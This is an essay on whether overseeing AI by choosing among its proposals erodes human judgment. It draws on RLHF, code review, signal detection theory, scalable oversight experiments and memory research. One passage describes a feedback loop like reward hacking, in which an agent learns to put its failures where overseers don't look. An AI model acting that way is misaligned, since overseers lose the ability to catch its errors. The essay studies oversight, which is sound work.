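# Does choosing among AI-generated options erode the human overseer's own judgment?

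## How people oversee AI by choosing among its proposals

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires the organisations using those systems to assign oversight to people with the right competence and training. The Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, as Gan and Gan point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

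In much human oversight of AI, an AI system produces one or more proposals (an answer, a plan, or a change to a program), and a person, the overseer, compares them, ranks them, or approves or rejects one. Any such arrangement can be called oversight by selection. The overseer doesn't have to produce anything herself, but she needs evaluative skill, the ability to tell acceptable proposals from flawed ones. Many of the people who have that skill today got it by doing the work for years. Does someone who stops producing and only chooses keep the skill, sharpen it or lose it?

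### The main forms

Comparing two answers has the widest reach, because developers use the results to train the AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows a rater a prompt with two answers from a model, and the rater marks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r* such that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. Google, for instance, lists human preference data among the material it used in the later stages of training Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. A rater's mistakes can therefore shape the answers that everyone else gets. The rater also judges only which answer is better,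 so she can end up choosing a bad answer when both are bad.

Picking the best of several drafts is more familiar. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. They found that scientists exploring new research directions often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. A scientist who receives five suggestions must then decide which, if any, deserves a year of work. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. A set of five will contain at least one acceptable draft about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But a user who cannot tell good drafts from bad ones, and picks at random, will get an acceptable one only 30% of the time, the same as if she had received a single draft.

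AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, often present just one proposal. The agent stops and displays a plan or an action, and the user allows or refuses it. OpenAI built such confirmations into ChatGPT agent, the version of its chatbot that acts on a user's behalf. Clicking to approve is easy, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that to judge the proposal, the user has to assess each step as an expert in the task would, keep track of the whole plan and anticipate unintended outcomes, all while pursuing her original goal. She also has no other plan to compare the proposal with, so she has to supply the standard herself.

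Code review predates AI. A programmer reads a colleague's proposed change, looks at the tests, and accepts the change or sends it back. AI changes how much of the work is reviewing rather than writing. AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, which developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Ten years ago, reviewers spent the rest of their day writing their own code, and this shift removes that practice.

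### How much AI work people now review

The AI-generated share of code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that Claude writes 90% of its code, as LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). According to Infobae's article on the filing, "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026), Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line. The code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, Infobae also reported.

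With that increase, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same pace. Volume of code is a crude measure, and some of the added code may need little scrutiny. Even so, much of the checking must now be less thorough, limited to samples, or done by other software.

Research is moving the same way, more slowly. Huamani reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at the time. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents at OpenAI finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that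 last two to four hours. A person still has to step in on the rest.

According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that some components of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". The 88% figure covers both engineers who work out the design and leave the typing to an AI and engineers who read the finished change and approve it, though the former get much more practice.

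Scientists outside the AI companies describe something similar. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 of them, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify output. In the ChatGPT data, Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. The messages don't show what happened after the other two thirds, when some scientists will have checked the answer on paper or at the bench and others will have used it without checking.

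These figures show that reviewing AI work is common, but they don't measure how many hours people spend on it, how well they do it, or how it affects them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics partly because existing data, mostly benchmark scores, don't show whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as that research accelerates.

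### Deference, fatigue, deskilling and skill that never formed

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. If she signed off a draft that lacked a cap on her client's liability, there would be at least four quite different possible explanations.

A reviewer who approves an AI-drafted contract with a missing clause may have deferred to the system. She would have noticed the gap if she had read the contract without expecting it to be sound, but the system's drafts nearly always are. Researchers also study this as automation bias. Or she may have been tired, because this was her fortieth contract of the afternoon and she had stopped reading closely around the twenty-fifth. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same thing, called "approval fatigue", in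 people who click through an agent's permission requests. A third possibility is deskilling, a lasting decline in a skill she once had. Two years ago she would have noticed the missing clause, but now she would overlook it even when rested, whoever wrote the draft. If the reviewer was instead a junior colleague who joined after the firm adopted the system and has never drafted a contract, her judgment has not eroded, because she never developed the skill.

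Fairly simple tests can distinguish these explanations. If the firm hides the fact that an AI wrote the draft, along with any recommendation attached to it, the lawyer can't defer to the AI. A night's sleep and a short stack of drafts remove fatigue. Deskilling would remain after both changes, but telling it from a skill that never formed requires a record of the same person's earlier performance, which few organisations are likely to have. The remedies also differ. A firm can treat deference by changing what appears on the screen and fatigue by changing the workload, while deskilling calls for renewed practice and an unformed skill calls for an apprenticeship.

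Gan and Gan similarly distinguish a reviewer who defers to an aid from one whose competence has deteriorated. They distinguish both from an expert who merely hasn't followed the current situation, such as a partner who joins a negotiation halfway through. A good briefing can bring that expert up to date in an hour.

Discussions of AI oversight often fail to distinguish deferring to AI from losing the skill to judge without it. Mitchell and colleagues list deskilling, reduced vigilance and over-reliance side by side as effects of sustained AI use. That may be reasonable for their argument that current agent systems support overseers badly, since an error is missed either way. But the distinction matters a great deal for the question of erosion. An experiment in which doctors accept a wrong AI diagnosis shows deference, but not whether those doctors have become worse at diagnosis. They might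 do perfectly well the next day with the AI switched off. Deference could plausibly lead to erosion, since a lawyer who always defers never exercises her own judgment and may lose it in time, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

### Measuring whether the skill has changed

How often an overseer rejects proposals depends on both how well she separates flawed proposals from sound ones and how readily she rejects anything, so her rejection rate alone is not enough to tell whether her judgment has eroded. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, offers a way to measure the two separately.

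The theory starts from a simple picture. Each proposal leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. The impressions from sound proposals form a bell curve, those from flawed proposals form a second bell curve of the same width further to the right, and she rejects whatever falls above some threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two rates are enough to recover the distance:

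d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed proposals that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones she rejects. The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The formula works because moving the threshold shifts both z values by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the subtraction.

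Suppose a reviewer judges 500 proposals, 100 flawed and 400 sound. She rejects 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. Her hit rate is 0.80 and her false-alarm rate is 0.05, so her d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. Some months later she judges another 500 proposals with the same mix. The table shows two possible results of this second test.

| | Flawed rejected (of 100) | Sound rejected (of 400) | Share of all proposals rejected | d′ |
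|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 20% | 2.49 |
| Later, more lenient | 60 | 5 | 13% | 2.49 |
| Later, less skilled | 50 | 20 | 14% | 1.64 |

A manager who logged only rejections would see the rejection rate fall from 20% to 13% or 14% and could not tell the two outcomes apart. In the lenient case, the reviewer detects flaws as well as before but has raised her threshold for rejecting a proposal. She now passes 40 flawed proposals instead of 20, which may be a serious problem, but telling her to be stricter could fix it. In the less skilled case, her threshold for sound work is unchanged, but she misses half the flaws. If told to be stricter, she would catch more of them only by also rejecting more good work.

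Raw accuracy is also a poor guide. It falls only from 92% to 91% in the lenient case, and a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 80%.

The same measure, d′, applies to raters in RLHF. When a rater compares a sound answer with a flawed one, the theory predicts that she picks the sound one with a probability equal to the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2. This probability is about 96% at a d′ of 2.49 and 88% at 1.64, so the loss of skill shown in the table would triple the share of wrong labels going into training, from about 4% to 12%.

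Small tests give noisy results. With 100 flawed and 400 sound proposals, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so a fall of 0.84 is very unlikely to be chance, but a fall of 0.2 could be. The conditions of the test also matter, because a reviewer who works with an AI check may score well only because the check is good. Gan and Gan point out that a single measurement taken while the assistance is present cannot show whether the person is learning from it or losing skill, and they propose following the same people over time. The relevant score here is for unaided judgment, with no AI recommendation or check, on new cases so that memory of old ones does not help.

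A fair test also needs a comparison group, since people change over several months whatever they do. Ideally the experimenter would measure everyone's unaided d′, randomly assign some people to choose among AI proposals and others to do the same work themselves, and measure everyone again on new cases after several months. The experimenter would then check whether the choosers' d′ had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and compare that change with the other group's. If the choosers' d′ rose a little and the other group's rose a lot, the choosers would have lost no skill but would have gained less than if they had done the work themselves.

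## Three views of what choosing does to the chooser

Researchers disagree about how such an experiment would turn out and how much the result would matter. Some expect the choosers' unaided judgment to fall, because choosing gives them too little of the practice that built it. Others expect it to rise, at least when people find out how good each option was, because few jobs offer practice with that kind of feedback. Still others would rather measure how well people judge with their tools, since people will nearly always have those tools.

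### Choosing wears judgment down

This argument predates modern AI by decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stayed on to watch them and step in when something went wrong. She pointed out that stepping in takes more skill than the old job did, because something is already wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, but the operator who has to do it has mostly been watching.

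Bainbridge's central premise is that skill depends on use. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, she warned, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He may also struggle to tell whether a swinging gauge is due to a fault in the plant or to his own clumsy handling, so losing manual skill can make him worse at diagnosis too. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

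Bainbridge thought that a human operator couldn't properly check a computer's decisions as it made them. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, weighing more factors in less time. The operator can't redo its work fast enough to check it, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated those decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, his sense of what looks acceptable is an unreliable standard.

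Bainbridge comes close to discussing oversight by selection when she considers computers that give advice, including advice about which alternative actions are available, though most of her operators were not choosing among proposals. She objected that a person who follows advice reacts more slowly and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". This is a good objection to an operator who does whatever the computer recommends. It is much weaker against one who works out what each alternative would do to the plant before picking, since working that out is practice. Her argument therefore extends to oversight by selection only if people who choose mostly skip this step.

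Mitchell and colleagues argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight, they argue, takes critical thinking, knowledge of the field and a grasp of what the system is currently doing. People maintain these abilities by looking for evidence, considering other perspectives and doubting what they read, and they have fewer occasions to do so when an agent does the work. Approving the agent's steps doesn't replace this practice, because people tend to judge quickly and automatically once decisions become routine, and they don't easily switch to slow, deliberate analysis in the middle of a task. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents, for example, may assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are usually sensible, but developers who take them aren't practising how to read code.

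If they are right, better AI should make the problem worse. Suppose a lawyer reviews 40 drafts a day. If one draft in five is flawed, she has eight chances a day to find something wrong. If one in a thousand is flawed, she has one chance every five weeks. Bainbridge saw the same pattern in industrial plants. Operators who dealt with frequent alarms got plenty of experience in their normal work, so the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. The World Economic Forum article likewise concludes that a better-performing system can weaken oversight.

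Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through which weak oversight could change the AI itself. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents using measures such as how often users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve a vague plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one might have withheld approval. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which invite even less scrutiny from the next overseer. This can happen without any developer intending it, and Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might also learn to confine its failures to those parts of its work.

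How much damage such a loop does depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In the RLHF formula, if a share *p* of raters prefers a sound answer to a flawed one, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With careful raters and a *p* of 0.96, the gap is about 3.2 in favour of the sound answer. With worse raters and a *p* of 0.88, it shrinks to 2.0, but training still pushes the model the right way. If the flawed answer is so fluent that 60% of raters prefer it, *p* is 0.40 and the gap is −0.4, so training pushes the model towards the flaw. Scattered mistakes therefore mostly weaken the training signal, while mistakes that many raters share can reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, which gives some reason to expect shared mistakes. Overseers who are merely tired or too trusting could also start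 the loop, without any lasting loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a multi-step plan is already running. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. These points show that adapting will be hard, but not that overseers' skills will decline in the meantime.

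If judgment does decline, the overseer may not notice. For example, a Go player who is stuck might ask an engine, a program that scores positions and moves, what to play. Once she has seen the engine's move, it looks natural, and she can think of good reasons for it. She may even feel that she would have found it herself with a little more time. But she has only followed an answer, and in her next game, without the engine, she may have no idea how to continue. Mathematics students have a similar experience when every line of a printed proof seems obvious until they have to prove something on their own. Bainbridge had a related worry about well-designed control panels. She wondered how much an operator would learn from information he could take in without having to think about it.

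An overseer who approves good proposals all day can have the same illusion of understanding, since she keeps agreeing with work that turns out well. The illusion doesn't show that she has lost any skill. Her job is to recognise good moves, which is usually easier than finding them. But a move may look natural to her because she knows the engine scores it highly, so to find out whether she can recognise good moves, she would have to judge them with the scores hidden.

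### Choosing trains judgment

The opposite case begins with people who use AI to study. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) looked at professional Go players, who train with an engine but are not allowed to consult one during a match. The paper distinguishes AI that assists, which improves the work a person is doing now, from AI that instructs, which leaves the person better at the work when the AI is gone.

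An earlier version of the study, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, illustrates assistance with a calculator, which makes its user faster and more accurate but may weaken her arithmetic. Even that loss is open to doubt, since Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point to two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also note that a calculator leaves its user to compose a line of thought, while generative AI can do that for her, so these findings may not apply to AI.

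The strongest argument for instruction is that unaided practice is often poor. Before engines, a Go player learned from books, from old games and from going over her own games with colleagues, who argued about which move had been the mistake but could not measure how bad it was. A game gave her one result for a hundred or more of her own moves, and she might have won in spite of a bad one. A modern engine suggests three to five moves in any position, gives the probability of winning after each, and shows how play would probably continue. Shin Jin-seo, who ranked first in the world in 2020, said he considers a move an error if it lowers his chance of winning from 60% to 40%, and a critical mistake if it lowers it from 80% to 20%.

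Choi and colleagues extend this reasoning to decision-makers in general. People evaluate options by criteria they have learned from experience, and some of those criteria are wrong. Each time a person compares her choice with a better one, she has a chance to correct them. She keeps the corrected criteria, so she should decide better even without AI. Many professionals have more to gain from this than Go players did, because a set of scored alternatives could give them the first regular feedback of their careers. A lawyer may learn about a missing clause years later, if the contract leads to a dispute, and an emergency doctor may never hear what became of a patient she sent home.

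After strong Go engines became public, professional players chose better moves in matches where they could not use them. Researchers dispute how much of the improvement comes from understanding.

People who hold this view can also argue that someone can learn to judge work without producing it. A good editor can improve a novel without being able to write one, and a gymnastics coach can spot a fault in a routine that she could not perform. They have practised judging thousands of manuscripts or routines and have seen how those turned out. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that AI raters can learn this way too. People who fact-checked AI-written sentences improved with practice, without writing the sentences themselves. However, this was an active kind of judging, since they could search the web for themselves. Bainbridge also gives a reason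 for caution, reporting that simple training in recognising faults was not enough to prepare plant operators for unfamiliar faults or to teach them what to do next.

The Go player's way of studying also differs from most oversight by selection. She commits to a move before she sees the engine's recommendation, so the comparison exposes a gap in her own thinking, and a score shows how large it was. A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually doesn't write her own first, and usually nobody tells her afterward whether she chose correctly. Her employer could change both, but until then the argument from Go gives little reason to expect that she will improve.

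### Judging well with tools

Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, start from something like Bainbridge's impossible task. If nobody can check a system's work unaided, then even perfectly preserved unaided judgment would not be enough. Oversight is meant to stop bad proposals, and the outcome is the same whether a person spots the flaw alone or with another AI's help. On this view, one should assess how well the person and her tools perform together.

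This view has some support in philosophy. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he always has it with him, can consult it easily and believes what is written in it without checking. On this account, testing an overseer without her tools would be a bit like testing someone with part of her memory missing. But Margondai and colleagues object that people should not believe AI output without checking it. For an overseer, this objection is close to decisive, because her job is to check AI output before believing it.

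Margondai and colleagues more usefully distinguish two things people call "judgment": knowing what one wants and being able to verify that one has got it. They see no obvious reason why handing over work should erode the first, but they think verifying needs practice. A defender of aided judgment can accept this and reply that people should keep deciding what counts as success while tools take on more of the verifying. That reply depends on whether the tools are good enough.

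Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave an early and encouraging answer in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They built on sandwiching, a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In sandwiching, ordinary people try to get reliable work out of an AI that is better than they are at a task but worse than experts, and researchers then use the experts' knowledge to check whether they succeeded. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from difficult exams and others about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI model that was often wrong.

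| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants did better than the model largely by cross-examining it. They asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, so they wouldn't get attached to a wrong one. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, often after resetting the conversation, and looked for contradictions. For the story, they asked for quotations they could check. They exercised a good deal of judgment even though none of them was an expert in the subjects.

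The experiment was small, with results from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task who had beaten the model unaided and so did not fit the design. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which people overseeing a system more capable than themselves would not. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. On the exam questions, confidence went from 54% to 80%. Bowman and colleagues did not think their simple method would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems.

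Other researchers had AI systems write critiques for the overseer to read. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, did better than individual people. However, Jain and colleagues point out that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep a human in the process.

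Debate is a more elaborate method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. It resembles choosing between two proposals, except that each comes with an opposing AI that tries to expose its faults. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate with non-experts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using little-known developments in science and technology as topics. They gave about half of the participants a false belief about the topic beforehand. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy did not improve (51% before, 49% after).

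Even 58% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had read to a related question the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question went from 51% to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So debate helped people judge the question being debated, but it remains unclear whether they learned anything they could use afterwards.

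Jain and colleagues found a clearer but limited benefit. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. However, the humans did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Leaving those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the humans search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it to 91.3%, which removed nearly 30% of the AI's original errors. The best assistance in this experiment gave raters only this evidence and left the judgment to them. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence relied on it too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and assistance that steered them towards an answer did harm.

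The largest recent test resembles oversight by selection, and its results are discouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Working without help, groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. But the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached 78.0%.

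Shi and colleagues then showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage raters from deferring to Sonnet's top answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet alone got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. At that rate, they could correct Sonnet on only about 7% of all items, and the best possible combined score would drop from 78.0% to about 72.4%. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list found the right one only 11% of the time in one set of tasks and 16% in another. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time, so the wrong answers must have been more convincing than the right ones. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not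 establish that the assistance caused the fall in accuracy.

The evidence so far is mixed. Margondai and colleagues note that debate raised weaker judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% in one well-known experiment, but that the debaters had information the judges lacked, and that the gains shrink or disappear in other settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Aided judgment can clearly beat unaided judgment, but a person can add to what the AI achieves only if she is sometimes right when it is wrong. Anything that erodes that ability, temporarily or permanently, reduces how much even the best tools can help her.

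### Where the views part

Nearly all the people who hold these views would accept that unused skills fade, that people learn from good feedback, and that tools help. They disagree mainly on five points.

1. Whether choosing exercises the skill. Bainbridge saw no practice in following advice, while Choi and colleagues see a great deal in comparing one's own choice with better ones. Both may be right about the people they describe, in which case it matters what overseers actually do in the seconds before they click.

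2. Whether judging depends on producing. If a reviewer can only recognise a bad contract because she has drafted many, her judgment should fade after she stops drafting, however carefully she reviews. If judging is a skill of its own, as the example of the editor suggests, careful reviewing with feedback could maintain it.

3. Whether the failures that researchers observe are momentary or lasting. Shi and colleagues' raters missed correct answers while the AI's wrong ones were on the screen, which could be deference and nothing more. Mitchell and colleagues expect repeated lapses to become a lasting loss.

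4. Whether the gains in board games carry over. A Go engine is far stronger than any human player, and every game has a winner, so a player seldom goes wrong by learning to agree with the engine. An overseer is there for the cases in which the AI is wrong. If the AI that makes the proposals also scores them, she may learn to share its mistakes.

5. How often people must judge alone. Suppose an overseer's unaided judgment declines so far that she catches 50% of flawed proposals instead of 80%, but she works without a reliable AI check only 1% of the time. She would then miss 3 more flawed proposals in every 1,000, which an organisation might accept. But if the check tends to fail on the same proposals that the AI gets badly wrong, those 3 could be the ones that matter most.

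## Whether choosing teaches less than producing

People remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and it seems to support Bainbridge's complaint that following advice gives an operator no practice. By this reasoning, a lawyer who reads AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them should remember less from each one. But an overseer who compares several proposals does more than read. She is more like a student taking a multiple-choice test, and experiments on those tests have had more mixed results.

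### Producing and reading

To measure the effect fairly, an experimenter has to get people to produce the same words that others read. Otherwise the producers may pick words they find easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, solved this problem with index cards. In the "generate" condition, a student learned a rule, such as "synonym", and got a card showing one word and the first letter of another. Given "rapid" and "f", nearly everyone came up with "fast". In the "read" condition, the card showed both words. All the students said both words aloud, so the producers got no extra practice from speaking.

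In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards and then tried to pick out the words they had seen from sets of three. Students who had generated the words recognised more of them than students who had read them, and were more confident when they were right. The advantage held for synonyms, opposites and rhymes, whether the pace was fixed or set by the student. It also appeared in a second experiment, whether or not students knew that a test was coming. In the fifth experiment, students learned rhyming pairs over five rounds and recalled on average 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

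Producing something can improve memory of only the part produced. Slamecka and Graf tested whether students recognized the first word of rhyming pairs they had studied. Students who had generated the second word did no better than students who had read both, although they must have looked at the first word to find a rhyme. If the same is true of contracts, a lawyer who writes one clause of an AI's draft will remember that clause better but not necessarily the rest.

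Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues pooled 86 studies in 2007 and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations for generating. Across 126 articles published between 1978 and 2019, the average advantage is about 10 percentage points. Small studies tend to report larger effects, and correcting for this reduces the advantage to about 8 points. The advantage is larger when the test comes more than a day after learning.

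The gap also depends on the design of the experiment. It is about 14 points when the same people generate some words and read others, but about 7 when different people do each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) argued that the first design inflates the effect, partly because people who do both pay more attention to some items than to others. The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to someone who has stopped producing altogether, though the larger one may apply to an engineer who still writes some code herself and skims the AI's.

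The extra effort of producing can't be the only reason for its advantage, because harder generation tasks give no larger advantage than easy ones (about 17 points against 18). Hirshman and Bjork concluded that at least two mechanisms are involved, because no single one could explain how the effect changed between tests with a cue and tests without one. Generating a word makes a person attend to what is distinctive about it and strengthens the link between the word and its cue. Meaning matters too, since people gain almost nothing from generating nonsense words.

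If that account is right, an overseer might get some of the benefit without producing anything, but she would have to notice what is distinctive about each proposal and work out how it relates to the task. She would do both if she compared two contracts clause by clause, but neither if she only checked that they looked professional.

### Choosing among answers

*Test format and corrective feedback modify the effect of testing* (Kang, McDermott and Roediger, 2007) directly compared choosing answers with producing them. Forty-eight students each read four psychology papers of about 2,500 words. After one paper they answered four-option multiple-choice questions, and after another they answered questions in their own words. After a third they read statements containing the answers, and after the fourth they filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Three days later they took a test on all four papers,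 with both types of question.

In the first experiment, nobody told the students whether their practice answers were right. In a second experiment, 48 other students saw the correct answer after each response, and this changed which kind of practice worked better.

| | Later multiple-choice questions | Later short-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answers shown in practice | Choosing ahead (0.36 SD) | Choosing ahead (0.45 SD) |
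| Correct answers shown in practice | Producing ahead (0.41 SD) | No reliable difference |

Without feedback, students learned more from choosing answers than from producing them, probably because they got 86% of the practice questions right when choosing and only 54% when producing. A student who can't think of the answer and never sees it has little to remember. Still, choosing did not reliably teach more than reading the answers.

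Students who had written a wrong answer in practice got the same question right on the later multiple-choice test 84% of the time if they had received feedback, compared with 59% if they had not. Producing answers also made students better at choosing them, even though the test exactly matched the practice of students who had practiced by choosing, and people would be expected to do best on a test that matches their practice. This matters for oversight because it supports the idea that producing trains judgment, provided the producer finds out the right answer.

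Most overseers don't get such feedback, so in that respect the first experiment may be closer to their situation. But the students always had a correct answer among their four options, whereas an overseer may have to choose among three proposals that all have the same flaw, with nothing correct to learn from.

Other experiments mostly favour producing. *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom* (2007) reports that short-answer practice also gave larger gains than multiple-choice practice, both with lectures and in a college course. In *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, Butler and Roediger found such a difference a month after the lectures. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* reports that, in another university course, short-answer practice beat restudying only for content that students could retrieve,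 and multiple-choice practice did not beat restudying.

### Learning the wrong answer

Choosing can also teach people something false. When students in the first experiment by Kang and colleagues picked a wrong option on the practice test, they picked it again on the later multiple-choice test 65% of the time. They got 14% of the practice questions wrong, so they repeated an error on about 9% of all the questions. Showing them the correct answers cut the repetition rate to 30%. Students probably believed some of these wrong answers before the practice test, so the test may not have caused all the repeated errors.

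*The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (Roediger and Marsh, 2005) gives clearer evidence that the options themselves do some harm. Students took a multiple-choice test and then a general knowledge test with no options, on which they were warned not to guess. The first test helped overall, but the more wrong options students had read, the less it helped and the more often they gave one of those options as an answer. *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions* (Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger) attributes such errors to students who select a wrong option and then believe it. *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* (Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues) found that both the benefit and the false answers had shrunk after a week but not disappeared.

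Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, concluded that the positive effects of testing outweigh the harm from the false facts that students pick up. That balance depends on how often people choose correctly. In *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, extra wrong options improved later memory for word lists but harmed memory for facts from prose, and performance on the first test was critical to the effect.

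Overseers of AI may be in a worse position than these students. A teacher writes wrong options to be fair as well as tempting, but an AI's wrong answers can be more persuasive than its right ones, as they were for the raters studied by Shi and colleagues. If people come to believe the wrong options they pick, a rater in that position could get worse with practice, because she would be practising the wrong standard. Better feedback would address this problem, but more choosing without feedback could add to it. This is a prediction, because nobody in the multiple-choice experiments was judging AI proposals.

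### When wrong options help

Wrong options can also be the most useful part of a multiple-choice question. In *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges* (2012), Little, Bjork and colleagues gave students two 1,100-word passages, about Yellowstone Park and Saturn, and tested them on one. One question asked which geyser in Yellowstone is the tallest and offered four real geysers, including Steamboat Geyser (the right answer) and Castle Geyser. A student who knows that Castle Geyser is the oldest can rule it out. Other students answered the same question with no options.

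Five minutes later, all the students answered new questions, such as which geyser is the oldest. In the second of two experiments, with 96 students, those who had taken the multiple-choice test did better on these related questions than on comparable questions about the passage they had not been tested on. Students who had produced their answers got no such benefit. In the first experiment, with only 32 students, producing answers had made them worse on related questions, while the gain from choosing was too small to be reliable.

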